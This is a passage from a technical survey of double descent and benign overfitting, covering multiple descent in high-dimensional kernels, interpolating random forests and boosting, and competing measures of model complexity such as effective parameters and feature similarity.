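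The hidden ridge in high dimension arises in the same way. The diagonal of the kernel matrix exceeds its smooth approximation by γ because each point is much more similar to itself than to any other point. In a fixed dimension, the points get closer together as n grows and this excess disappears for a fixed smooth kernel, so the analyst has to add a spike to the kernel and narrow it as n grows.

Norm minimisation does not prevent thin spikes here because the second kernel changes the norm. In the combined norm, a spike of height v has a squared norm of at most v²/ρ, however narrow it is, whereas its ordinary Sobolev norm is large when it is narrow. The interpolant's Sobolev norm is far above the minimum, so the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues does not apply to it.

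Singular weights, like spiky-smooth kernels, separate a smooth fit from the spikes that reproduce the noise. A singular kernel has an infinite spike of fixed shape, and the smoother's bandwidth shrinks slowly. A spiky-smooth kernel has a finite spike that must narrow as n grows. The objection about altering a good estimator at the data points applies to both, but it is easier to see with the spiky-smooth kernel, because its formula is a ridge fit plus corrections. Interpolation is harmless in this construction, but all of the predictive accuracy comes from the ridge fit.

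### Several peaks as the sample grows

In high dimension d, the risk of a ridgeless fit can rise and fall several times as the sample size n grows, even though training error is zero throughout. This happens because the kernel's eigenvalues fall in steps. For many kernels, about d^i eigenvalues have size about d^(−i), for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. On a sphere, the i-th step corresponds to polynomials of degree i.

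The kernel exp(⟨x, z⟩) on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions has about 100 eigenvalues near 0.01 for linear functions, 5,000 near 0.0001 for quadratic ones and 167,000 near 0.000001 for cubic ones. Inserting these eigenvalues into the formula that Mallinar and colleagues used gives the part of the excess risk due to noise.

| n | Excess risk from noise, divided by σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
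| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 7,500 | 0.45 |
| 40,000 | 0.27 |

The peaks occur at sample sizes somewhat above the number of linear functions and the number of quadratic functions. Near each peak, there are just enough data to determine the coefficients of one degree, and the fit resembles least squares at p = n. The higher-degree functions act as an implicit ridge penalty and keep the peak finite. These peaks are not double descent as defined here, because the training error does not change at them.

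The same formula shows where noise becomes harmless. When n lies between d^i and d^(i+1), the noise contributes roughly

σ²(d^i/n + n/d^(i+1)),

up to constants. The first term comes from functions that the fit has learned, and the second from those one degree higher that it has begun to learn. Both terms vanish as d grows if n is proportional to d^t and t is not a whole number. Midway between two powers, at n = d^(i+1/2), the sum is 2σ²/√d. This gives 0.2σ² for d = 100 and n = 1,000, close to the value in the table. At whole powers of d, the noise does not average out. The setting of Liang and Rakhlin, with n proportional to d, is such a case, which is why they needed favourable eigenvalue decay in the inputs.

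Low variance helps little if the fit cannot represent f. With n between d^i and d^(i+1), the kernel can learn polynomials only up to about degree i and predicts roughly zero for the rest of f. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) proved in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* that rotation-invariant kernels, including the Gaussian, are inconsistent in high dimension unless f is a low-degree polynomial. Their result concerns kernel ridge regression, so adding a penalty does not remove the problem. Benign overfitting in high dimension is therefore possible mainly for targets that are low-degree polynomials.

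Researchers first proved multiple descent for inner-product kernels on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are known exactly. In *Extending to Product Kernels*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended the results to kernels that are products over the coordinates, including the Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs. Their proofs use only the eigenvalues, not the special properties of polynomials on a sphere. They again found multiple descent in the sample size n, along with plateaus where the rate of convergence does not improve as n grows. All their theorems assume λ > 0, so they apply to penalised regression and not to the interpolating fit.

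The limit on the degree is also less settled for general inputs. According to Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, kernel methods are expected to fit polynomials up to degree t, rounded down, when n is proportional to d^t. This had been proved for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or over the corners of a cube, but for more general inputs the known limit was 2t, rounded down. The paper lowers it to 4t/3, rounded down, for normally distributed inputs with unequal variances, with the sum of the variances in place of d. When n is proportional to the cube of that sum, the limit falls from degree 6 to degree 4, while the expected value is 3.

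Kaushik and colleagues also show that the Hermite polynomial basis they use cannot give a limit below 4t/3, even when all variances are equal. In that case, they reach the expected degree by separating each input into its length and direction, since the directions are spread evenly over a sphere. With unequal variances the directions are not evenly spread, and finding a suitable basis remains an open problem.

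## Decision trees, random forests and boosting

In a fixed dimension, a ridgeless kernel fit spreads the noise in each response over a constant share of the input space, unless the analyst builds a narrow spike into the kernel. Averages of decision trees may confine the noise without a spike. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argued that random forests and AdaBoost, a boosting method, predict so well because they fit every training label exactly while confining the noise. Belkin and colleagues (2019) presented forests and boosted trees as further examples of double descent.

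### How averaging confines a noisy label

A random forest grows many trees, each on a bootstrap sample of n draws with replacement from the n training points. At each cut, it considers only a random subset of the input coordinates. In classification, the trees usually grow until every leaf is pure, and the forest takes a majority vote.

Such a forest fits the training labels even though no tree is trained on every point. A bootstrap sample contains a given point with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Every tree trained on that point returns its label, so the majority vote does too.

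In regression, a forest averages its trees' predictions instead of taking a vote, and its fitted value at xᵢ is about 0.63yᵢ plus 0.37 times the average prediction of the trees trained without that point. If those trees predict f(xᵢ) well, the residual is about 0.37εᵢ and the training error is about 0.14σ². A regression forest therefore interpolates noisy data only if every tree uses the whole sample.

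AdaBoost grows its trees in sequence. After each round it gives more weight to the training points that the latest tree misclassified. For example, if a tree has a weighted error of 20%, AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the points that tree misclassified by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The final classifier is a weighted vote in which more accurate trees count for more.

Wyner and colleagues attribute the accuracy of random forests to the shapes of the trees' leaves. A deep tree isolates a mislabelled point in a small box, often a long thin strip. Strips from different trees run in different directions and overlap mainly near the point, so the majority vote is wrong only there. Wyner and colleagues call the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

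To test this, they placed 400 training points in the unit square and labelled 80 of them −1 and the rest +1, regardless of position. The best classifier predicts +1 everywhere. One-nearest-neighbour matched it on 79% of the square, AdaBoost with 100 trees on 87% and a forest of 500 trees on 94%. All three fitted every training label.

They repeated the test in 20 dimensions with 5,000 points, a fifth of them labelled −1. AdaBoost's disagreement with the best classifier peaked at 14% of new points after nine rounds, then fell to 1.8% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000. A forest disagreed with the best classifier at one point in 10,000.

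AdaBoost's continued improvement is harder to explain than a forest's, because each tree depends on the ones before it. Wyner and colleagues split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block's weighted vote fits the training labels by itself, so the whole classifier is a sum of ten interpolating classifiers. In a five-dimensional simulation with 400 points, AdaBoost fitted the data after ten rounds. Its disagreement with the best classifier then fell from 19% to 15% by round 100, on average over 200 repetitions. The blocks made partly different mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 between groups of trees in a forest.

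Real data gave similar results. Wyner and colleagues flipped the labels of 100 training examples from a dataset of 5,404 recordings, where the task was to tell nasal from oral vowels. Test error rose from 9.4% to 10.0% for the random forest, from 9.0% to 10.2% for AdaBoost and from 10.5% to 12.6% for one-nearest-neighbour.

These experiments are good evidence that averaged trees can fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that forests predict well *because* they fit those labels. In the pure-noise simulation, a tree with a single leaf would have matched the best classifier everywhere, as Wyner and colleagues acknowledge for pruned trees. They compared forests with one-nearest-neighbour and a single pruned tree, neither of which averages trees, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the exact fit from that of averaging. For boosting, they also varied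 the depth of the trees. In one run of the five-dimensional simulation, boosting with deep trees disagreed with the best classifier on 11.6% of new points, while boosting with single-cut trees, which could not fit the data, disagreed on 14.1%. Deep trees differ from single-cut trees in more than training error, so this gap may not be due only to the closer fit.

Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, call the link between exact fit and accuracy a chicken-and-egg problem, since the exact fit may be a harmless side effect of an accurate method. They favour an explanation based on regularisation, in which resampling, random choice of coordinates and limited depth restrain the fit. In their account, shallow trees make better forests than deep ones when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

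### Leaves first, then trees

Belkin and colleagues trained trees on 10,000 MNIST digits with squared error. They let each cut consider 28 of the 784 pixels and turned bootstrap sampling off, so that one tree could interpolate. They then increased the number of parameters in two stages:

1. They raised the maximum number of leaves in one tree until the tree fitted the training data exactly.
2. They kept the trees at full size and averaged more and more of them.

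Test error fell, rose as the single tree approached an exact fit to the training data, and fell again as trees were added. The curve had a similar shape with bootstrap sampling. The U shape before that point was less apparent in the number of misclassified digits than in squared error.

In the boosting experiment, each new tree had at most ten leaves and was fit to the errors of the trees before it. The algorithm added 85% of each new tree's prediction to the total, a large step that drives training error to zero quickly. Once the boosted model interpolated, Belkin and colleagues averaged several models, each grown with different random choices. This again produced a double descent curve, which was less apparent with a 10% step.

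They interpret both curves in the same way as those for random features, reasoning that an average of several interpolating trees still interpolates but is smoother than any one of them.

### Averaging as an explanation of the second descent

Three responses to this work make the same objection: the second stage doesn't make the model more complex. The case rests on a standard calculation. Suppose that each tree's prediction at a new input has variance v, and that the predictions of two trees have correlation c. The average of B trees then has the same bias as one tree and the variance

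v(c + (1 − c)/B).

With c = 0.2, the formula gives v for one tree, 0.6v for two, 0.36v for five and 0.24v for twenty, levelling off at 0.2v. Error therefore drops steeply as soon as the second stage begins and never rises again. The formula does not require the trees to interpolate. Zhou and Mentch compare forests to U-statistics, classical estimators that average one function over many subsamples, and conclude that a second drop should appear even in forests of shallow trees.

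Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, notes that a random forest does not fit its trees jointly to the training responses. In boosting, each tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones, and least squares chooses all the coefficients jointly. Each tree in a forest would be the same without the others. Averaging trees that each leave out part of the training data will not produce an exact fit, so adding trees does not take the model past an interpolation threshold.

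Goulet Coulombe also explains why full-depth trees do so little harm in a forest. Once a tree has made its useful cuts, further cuts divide a region in which f is constant and only noise remains. The algorithm never revisits earlier cuts, so the later ones cannot alter them. If the region holds N points and the cuts are random enough, each full-depth tree predicts a randomly chosen one of the N responses at a new input. The average over many trees is the mean of the region, which is what a well-pruned tree would predict, and its variance is σ²/N. In simulations with 400 training points and five different data-generating rules, forests never got worse as their trees deepened, while single trees eventually did. The result for forests held both when the signal was four times as strong as the noise and when the two were equal. Zhou and Mentch's case for shallow trees applies when the signal is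 very weak, so the two findings are compatible.

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, base the objection on learning theory. A known bound on the test error of a weighted vote contains the weighted average of the trees' complexities, not their total, so with equal weights, adding trees of the same size leaves the bound unchanged. They therefore propose measuring a forest's complexity by the average size of its trees.

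They tested the proposal on five datasets with 15,000 to 45,000 observations each, using 256 trees and between 2 and 16,384 leaves per tree. As the number of leaves grew, the error of a single tree was U-shaped on four datasets and kept falling on the other. The forest's error kept falling on four datasets and showed slight overfitting on the other, a census dataset.

Buschjäger and Morik's results also show a weakness in the proposed measure. The forests had a higher average complexity than single trees on four of the five datasets and still predicted better. A forest trained to imitate an overfitted tree had even higher complexity, yet its error did not start to rise. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more than complexity. Average tree size stays fixed as trees are added, but it cannot predict which model will do better.

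### Moving the switch

If the second descent comes from averaging, it should begin wherever the averaging begins. Curth and colleagues tested this by repeating the MNIST experiments and varying leaves and trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, squared test error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, the error fell and then levelled off as they added trees. They then followed Belkin and colleagues in adding leaves first and trees second, but switched at different tree sizes. The error peak moved with the switching point and disappeared when they switched early enough.

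The boosting experiment showed the same separation, with error U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of boosting rounds and L-shaped in the number of averaged models. The same paper extends the argument to random-feature regression and proposes a way to measure the effective number of parameters for new inputs.

This test is strong evidence against the claim that the peak in the tree curves is tied to the interpolation threshold. The peak fell there in the original experiment because a single tree cannot grow further, so the experimenters had to start changing the other setting at that point. Varying the two settings along a single path can still produce a double descent curve, but the choice of path determines where the peak appears.

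The number of boosting rounds is a more natural measure of complexity than the number of trees in a forest, because each new boosted tree reduces the remaining training error. But test error need not be U-shaped as rounds increase. In Wyner and colleagues' 20-dimensional simulation, AdaBoost's error on new points peaked at round nine and then declined for hundreds of rounds. That experiment measured classification error on pure noise, whereas Curth and colleagues measured squared error on digits with very few wrong labels.

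### A replication on tuberculosis genomes

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated the tests on predicting a tuberculosis bacterium's resistance to the drug isoniazid from its genome. The dataset had 500 bacterial samples, half resistant, with 70% used for training and 30% for testing. The measure was mean squared error on labels of 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25.

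| What increases | Test error |
|---|---|
| Leaves in one tree | 0.137 at 2 leaves, 0.107 at 20, 0.194 at 500 |
| Trees of 100 leaves each | 0.136 for 1 tree, 0.097 for 50 |
| Leaves up to 500, then trees | peak of 0.145 at 500 leaves, then about 0.10 for 50 trees |
| Boosting rounds in one model | 0.123 at 10 rounds, 0.134 at 200 |
| Boosted models of 50 rounds each | 0.108 for 1 model, 0.042 for 20 |

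Only the two-stage path produced a double descent curve, in agreement with Curth and colleagues. The error values are less reliable than this pattern. For example, a single tree with 500 leaves has an error of 0.194 in the first row and 0.145 in the third, and a boosted model with 200 rounds has an error of 0.134 in the single-axis test but 0.081 on the two-stage path. The experiment also used one data split and one random seed, so it gives no estimate of chance variation.

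It is also unclear where the interpolation threshold lies. The data matrix has 765,413 rows and four columns, roughly one row for each genetic variant in each sample. If the trees learned from those rows, 500 leaves would be far too few to interpolate, and variants from the same bacterium could appear in both the training and the test data. If each row stood for a bacterium, a tree trained on the 350 training cases could not have 500 leaves. The study also includes a synthetic benchmark, but its test errors are as low as 0.048, far below the noise variance of 1 in the stated formula. No predictor could achieve that on noisy responses unless they had been rescaled.

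### Cross-entropy and the height of the peak

The experiments on trees mostly used squared error. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, followed the same two-stage path on 10,000 MNIST digits, once with the true training labels and once with random ones. They measured cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A single tree needed about 2,000 leaves to fit the true labels and up to 10,000 to fit the random ones. In both cases, cross-entropy on the test digits peaked near the threshold and then dropped sharply as they added up to 20 trees. The peak was more pronounced with random labels.

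With random labels, the expected test error depends heavily on how it is measured. A fully grown tree gives one class a probability of 1, so with ten classes it is wrong nine times in ten. Log loss is infinite when the true class has a probability of zero, so Cheng and Spiegel replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹², which gives each mistake a log loss of 27.6. The table gives the expected test error, with squared error summed over the ten classes and the 20 trees treated as independent.

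| Prediction | Misclassified | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully grown tree | 0.90 | 1.80 | 24.9 |
| Average of 20 trees | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Probability of 0.1 for every class | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.3 |

The share of misclassified digits does not change, squared error halves, and cross-entropy falls by a factor of more than ten. The height of the cross-entropy peak also depends on the floor on predicted probabilities. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², the first entry would be 12.4. The same effect occurs with true labels, but it is milder. As the leaves become pure, the tree replaces moderate probabilities with 0 or 1, which can raise cross-entropy sharply even if the predicted digit stays the same.

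Cheng and Spiegel compared the forests with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). A BART model is a sum of trees with a prior distribution that favours small trees and modest leaf values. The method draws many sums that are plausible given the data and the prior, and averages their predictions, rather than choosing one best sum. They averaged 400 draws at each size. BART's cross-entropy was much lower than the forest's near the threshold, and with random labels it stayed close to 2.3, the value for uniform guessing across the classes.

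Cheng and Spiegel interpret the peak as largely the result of committing to one fitted model instead of averaging over the plausible ones. For trees, this agrees with the objection that the second descent comes from averaging. The comparison is only suggestive, because BART averages fits and also restrains them through its prior. Cheng and Spiegel also note that their BART scores, which they clipped and rescaled into probabilities, are not true Bayesian predictions for classes. They followed the two-stage path throughout, so the experiment does not test whether the peak moves with the switch between stages.

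### Consistency of interpolating forests

An interpolating forest might still be consistent, even if forests have no threshold peak of their own. Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) studied this in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, for regression with inputs uniformly distributed over the unit cube. They trained every tree on the whole sample, except in some simulations, because a forest interpolates if all its trees do.

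The simplest forest they analysed is the centred forest. Each cut splits a box at its midpoint along a randomly chosen coordinate, regardless of the data. After log₂ n levels of cuts, a tree has n leaves, with one training point per leaf on average. But about 37% of the leaves are empty, and the tree predicts zero in those. The average over trees is therefore shrunk towards zero by about 37% at every sample size, so the forest is inconsistent unless the regression function f is zero. An exact fit would need more than 2 log₂ n levels, and therefore more than n² leaves, nearly all of them empty.

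Pooling across trees can make the empty leaves harmless. A kernel forest averages the responses of all training points that share a leaf with x in any tree, counting a point once for each tree in which it does. It is therefore a Nadaraya-Watson smoother whose kernel is the probability that two points share a leaf. Arnould and colleagues proved that the kernel forest is consistent with n leaves per tree when f is Lipschitz, the noise is normal and d is greater than 5. The kernel forest still doesn't fit the data exactly.

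The median forest does. It also picks a coordinate at random but cuts at the median of the points in the box, so if n is a power of two, log₂ n levels leave exactly one training point in every leaf. For functions with bounded slopes, Arnould and colleagues proved that the excess risk is at most

C₁(1 − 3/(4d))^(log₂ n) + σ²C₂/(log₂ n)^((d−1)/2),

where C₁ depends on d and the slopes of f, and C₂ depends on d. Both terms vanish as n grows if d is at least 2, which makes this the first proof that an exactly interpolating forest can be consistent.

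The first term is the bias, which shrinks like a power of n. The second is the variance, which shrinks only logarithmically. A rough calculation shows why. Each tree's prediction at x is a single noisy response, so the noise averages out only if different trees isolate different points. The shape of the box around x depends on how the tree divides its log₂ n cuts among the d coordinates. Most trees divide them nearly evenly, and the number of cuts along a coordinate typically varies by about √(log₂ n). The number of common shapes is therefore of order (log₂ n)^((d−1)/2), which matches the theorem. In three dimensions, if every shape isolated a different point, the forest would be about as noisy as an average of 24 responses at n = 1,000 and 48 at n = 1,000,000. In one dimension there is only one coordinate to cut, so all the trees are identical and the variance stays at σ².

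Interpolation is thus harmless for the median forest in the limit but slows its convergence considerably. If the trees stop a little earlier, at (1 − α)log₂ n levels for a small α, the excess risk falls like n^(−α), which is eventually much faster than any power of 1/log n. Singular kernel smoothers avoid this slowdown because they interpolate at every bandwidth, whereas a forest interpolates only at full depth.

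Breiman's forest, the version in common use, searches a random subset of coordinates for the cut that most reduces the squared training error. Because the cuts depend on the responses, the proofs for centred and median forests do not apply.

| Forest | Exact fit to noisy responses | Excess risk as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, at least n leaves | only with about n² leaves | stays positive (proved) |
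| Centred kernel, n leaves | no | tends to zero for d > 5 (proved) |
| Median, one point per leaf | yes | tends to zero for d ≥ 2 (proved) |
| Breiman's, whole sample | yes | falls towards zero in simulations |
| Breiman's, bootstrap samples | no | falls towards zero in simulations |

Arnould and colleagues proved a partial result for Breiman's forest without bootstrap sampling, assuming that every possible cut has a positive chance of occurring. They bounded the volume of the region where the prediction depends on a single training point, so that no noise averages out. With infinitely many trees, the expected volume is at most 1/n^(d−1), or a thousandth of the unit square for 1,000 points. This region must vanish for the forest to be consistent, but its vanishing does not guarantee consistency, since a prediction that depends on two or three points is still noisy.

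The simulations used 2,000 full-depth trees and several regression functions. The interpolating forest considered a third of the coordinates at each cut and used the whole sample for every tree. The other forest considered one coordinate at each cut and used bootstrap samples. The excess risk of both decreased towards zero as n grew. Simulations with finite samples cannot show whether the limit is exactly zero, especially if Breiman's forest converges as slowly as the variance bound for the median forest. In three dimensions, that bound only halves as n grows from a thousand to a million.

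## Whether double descent depends on how complexity is counted

When Curth and colleagues repeated the tree experiments, the error peak moved with the point at which they stopped adding leaves and began averaging trees. They argue that least squares on a growing basis has a similar switch at p = n, even though only the number of basis functions p changes, and that double descent comes from counting two kinds of growth on one axis. Other researchers have since proposed different axes, and the second descent remains on some of them and disappears on others.

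### Minimum-norm fitting as a reduction to n directions

For p > n, the minimum-norm coefficients are θ̂ = Σⱼ (1/dⱼ)(uⱼ · y)vⱼ. The sum has n terms, and dⱼ, uⱼ and vⱼ come from the singular value decomposition of the design matrix H. Write h(x) for the p basis functions at x, and define n new functions

bⱼ(x) = h(x) · vⱼ.

The minimum-norm prediction at x is then Σⱼ bⱼ(x)(uⱼ · y)/dⱼ. Suppose an analyst fits y by ordinary least squares on b₁, …, bₙ instead of the original basis. At the training inputs, the values of bⱼ form the vector dⱼuⱼ, so an exact fit needs coefficients γⱼ with Σⱼ γⱼdⱼuⱼ = y. Because the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, γⱼ = (uⱼ · y)/dⱼ, and the two predictions agree at every x.

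The vⱼ depend only on the inputs, so minimum-norm fitting amounts to finding n directions without using the responses, then using the responses to set n coefficients, however large p is. In the earlier example, with one data point at y = 1 and two features equal to 0.1 and 1, the single new function is (0.1z₁ + z₂)/1.005 at an input with features z₁ and z₂, and its coefficient is 1/1.005. For features 1 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.59, the same as the two minimum-norm coefficients give. Apart from centring the features, this procedure is principal component regression with every component kept.

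On this account, features beyond the n-th improve the directions used in the fit without adding fitted parameters. Curth and colleagues checked for this improvement using random Fourier features of MNIST digits. The k-th singular value grew substantially with p, especially for large k, so the fit amplified noise less.

### Several peaks made at will

The rewriting allows both k, the number of components in the regression, and p − k, the number of excess features, to vary. The excess features only help to build the components. In the usual sequence of fits, k equals p until p reaches n, so there are no excess features. After that, k stays at n and every new feature is an excess one.

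Curth and colleagues varied the number of components, k, and the number of excess features separately on 10,000 MNIST digits. With the number of excess features fixed, test error was U-shaped in k. With k fixed, error fell and levelled off as they added excess features. The usual sequence adds components until k = n and only excess features after that. When they switched to excess features before k reached n, the peak moved to the new switching point, or vanished if they switched early enough. Alternating between adding components and adding excess features produced several peaks, some at p > n, while training error fell steadily. A second descent also appeared in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

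According to the same paper, Chen and co-workers earlier produced multiple descents in linear regression by choosing the order in which informative and uninformative features are added. Here the data and features stay the same, and only the order of the two kinds of growth changes.

These experiments are weaker evidence for least squares than their counterparts are for trees. A regression on k < n components of p features is a different estimator from the minimum-norm fit. If error rises in one direction and falls in another, one can always choose a path that has a peak, and choose where the peak falls. The researchers had to decide to start averaging in the tree experiments, but least squares requires no such decision because the same formula covers every p and the rank of H stops growing at n. An analyst who keeps adding features will reach the peak at p = n. Comesaña Cimadevila hypothesises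 that double descent "uniquely emerges" when several dimensions of complexity share one axis. That claim is too strong for least squares unless one counts increasing p as two different operations.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

To avoid having to find the hidden axes of each method separately, Curth and colleagues define a generalized effective number of parameters. For any set of evaluation inputs it is

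n × (average over those inputs of w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)²),

where the wᵢ(x) are the weights on the training responses. For a linear smoother, the average variance at those inputs is σ²/n times this number. Other definitions of the effective number measure how much a response influences its own fitted value, which has no counterpart at an input outside the training set.

For k nearest neighbours, each of the k weights is 1/k, so the measure is n × k × (1/k²) = n/k, the classical count. For least squares with p ≤ n, evaluated at the training inputs, it is p. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the measure lies between 1 and n, and n divided by it acts as an effective number of neighbours.

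Interpolating rules with the same classical count can have different counts at new inputs. One nearest neighbour has n effective parameters everywhere. The singular-kernel smoother with 10,000 points in the unit square, a = 0.5 and h = 0.1 has 10,000 at its training inputs but only about 36 at new ones. A fully grown tree with one training point per leaf has n at new inputs. If twenty such trees each predict a different training response at x, their average has n/20 there.

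In the MNIST experiments with random features, the effective parameter count at the training inputs rose to n and stayed there, while the count at the test inputs fell once p passed n. The test-input count also fell as the number of averaged trees or boosted models grew. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the test-input count, the points from the second descent moved back to lower counts, and the curves became U-shaped. Each number of excess features or trees gave its own U, and with more of either, the curve was lower, further left and flatter on its rising side.

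### Why a fixed design has no second descent

In a fixed design, every interpolating model has the same expected squared error, 2σ², so adding parameters past the interpolation threshold does not change it. Curth and colleagues prove that interpolating models have equal loss for any loss function L. An interpolating model predicts yᵢ at each xᵢ, so its total loss is Σᵢ L(yᵢ, yᵢ′), where yᵢ′ is the new response at xᵢ, and this sum is the same for every such model.

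An interpolating linear smoother gives all its weight at xᵢ to yᵢ. A tree need not, because its leaves depend on the responses. If two training digits share a leaf and a label, each can have weight 1/2 and the fit is still exact. In the MNIST tree experiments, the leaves became pure before each held a single digit.

Curth illustrated the difference with a linear regression on n = 100 observations. The first 50 features contributed equally to a signal of variance 1, all later features were irrelevant, and the noise standard deviation was 0.5. The table gives expected test errors for this set-up, assuming the features are independent standard normal variables. The column for new inputs uses the exact formulas of Belkin, Hsu and Xu.

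| p | Error at the training inputs | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.48 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

At the training inputs, error is U-shaped up to p = 100 and then flat. At new inputs, error falls a second time, but the lowest point of that second descent, near p = 200, is about twice the error at p = 50. Curth concludes that double descent and the textbook trade-off are compatible because they belong to different settings. The impossibility result supports this for p > n, but it does not explain why error at new inputs peaks at p = n, and it gives no reason to prefer one complexity axis to another at new inputs.

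Random design also contradicts the textbook account in cases where the measure of complexity is not in dispute. For k nearest neighbours, every count of parameters rises as k falls, yet a smaller k need not reduce bias. Suppose f(x) = x², the test input is 0.5, and the two nearest training inputs are 0.4 and 0.7. On noiseless data, the nearest neighbour alone gives 0.16, an error of 0.09, while the average of the two gives 0.325, an error of 0.075. The average position of the two neighbours, 0.55, is closer to 0.5 than 0.4 is, which cuts the error due to poor matching from 0.09 to about 0.05. Averaging over a curved function adds back about 0.02.

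The matching part of the bias was orders of magnitude larger than the rest in Curth's nearest-neighbour simulation. It also dominated in a simulation with a linear f and ten correlated inputs, where averaging causes no bias. Bias at first falls as k grows, so the count n/k orders these rules by variance but not by bias.

### How close the effective number is to the test error

Allerbo and Schön object that the effective number at new inputs is nearly the quantity it is meant to explain. Suppose the responses are pure noise with mean zero and variance σ². A linear smoother then predicts Σᵢ wᵢ(x)yᵢ, and a new response is independent of that prediction, so the expected squared error is σ² + σ² Σᵢ wᵢ(x)². Averaged over test inputs, this is

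σ²(1 + effective number/n).

Test error is a straight line for every linear smoother when plotted against the effective number. They conclude that, "by construction", double descent cannot appear on this axis.

Their proof covers only pure noise. When there is a signal, the squared bias is added to the line, so the plot shows how the bias changes with the variance. The model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu with n = 40 and 100 features gives an example. For Gaussian features, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is np/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and n²/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. The next table lists this number alongside the excess risks for the two orders of adding features.

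| p | Effective number at new inputs | Excess risk, random order | Excess risk, most useful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 350 | 6.69 | 0.46 |
| 53 | 133 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The fits with 14 and 100 features have almost the same effective number of parameters. The larger model has eight times the excess risk of the smaller one when the most useful features come first, but less than half when the order is random. No single curve of risk against the effective number passes through these points, so the claim that there can be no double descent by construction is too strong. The claim that the curve folds back into a U also needs qualifying, because the folded curve has two branches whose relative height depends on bias, which the effective number does not measure.

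Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, base their count on the gap between error at new inputs and training error. For least squares on d Gaussian features with a linear truth, the expected gap is

σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

A model's complexity can be defined as the number of features d at which least squares would have the same gap between test and training error, so it ranges from 0 to n − 1 and need not be a whole number. The intrinsic version trains and tests the model on pure noise, which removes bias from the comparison. The emergent version uses the real responses.

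For an interpolating linear smoother, the intrinsic gap is σ²(1 + effective number/n), where the effective number is computed at new inputs. With this gap, the fit with 100 features and 40 observations counts as about 21 parameters, and one nearest neighbour with n = 100 counts as about 58. Patil and colleagues varied p from 1 to 300 in a simulation with n = 100 and a nonlinear true function. The intrinsic count fell once p exceeded n, and the best predictor had p > n but a fairly low intrinsic count.

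The emergent count is less useful for explaining double descent. An interpolating model has no training error, so the gap between test and training error is its test error, and the emergent count is an increasing function of that error. In the example with 100 features, the emergent count is about 37 because bias adds to it. Either version also requires estimates of the noise level and of prediction error at new inputs, usually from cross-validation. An analyst with those estimates can already compare the models directly.

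### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön prefer to measure what a model could fit, before any responses or penalty enter. Let φ(x) be the vector of features at x. Their feature-similarity complexity is

1 − E[cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′)],

where x and x′ are two random inputs. If all the feature vectors point the same way, the prediction at one input largely fixes the prediction at every other, and the complexity is 0. If they are all perpendicular, the model can choose each prediction freely and the complexity is 1. Methods with a kernel but no features use the normalised kernel in place of the cosine. For k nearest neighbours the value on n training points is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1), so with n = 100 it is 1 for k = 1, 0.96 for k = 5 and 0.51 for k = 50.

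Feature-similarity complexity does not depend on the ridge penalty λ, because λ changes the fitted function but not the features. A Gaussian kernel with a short bandwidth therefore has a high complexity by this measure for any λ, while its effective number falls as λ grows. Allerbo and Schön describe this as the difference between the complexity of a model and that of a function it produces.

They repeated the 2019 experiments with the new measure on the horizontal axis.

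- For random Fourier features, complexity rose with p and the second descent remained.
- For forests, complexity rose along the whole of the original path, leaves first and then trees, and the second descent remained, with or without bootstrap sampling.
- For boosted trees on small images of cats and dogs, test error showed double descent in the maximum depth of the trees. It did not when they plotted it against their measure.
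- For networks with one hidden layer, the double descent in the number of hidden units also disappeared, on MNIST and on the cat and dog images.

In the boosting and network experiments, complexity eventually fell as the models grew, which suggests that a large model can adapt to the data without becoming more complex than necessary. The boosting result does not apply directly to the 2019 curve, which came from adding boosting rounds and then averaging whole models.

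The results for random features and forests follow from how each complexity measure changes with p. If a measure rises strictly with p, replotting the error against it keeps every peak and dip. The second descent therefore survives on the axis based on feature similarity, because similarity falls as features or trees accumulate. It disappears on the other axis because the effective number of parameters falls. The disagreement is over whether adding trees makes a model more complex. An average of trees can represent more functions than a single tree, and the similarity-based measure reflects this. Its predictions also depend less on any one response, which is reflected in the effective number of parameters.

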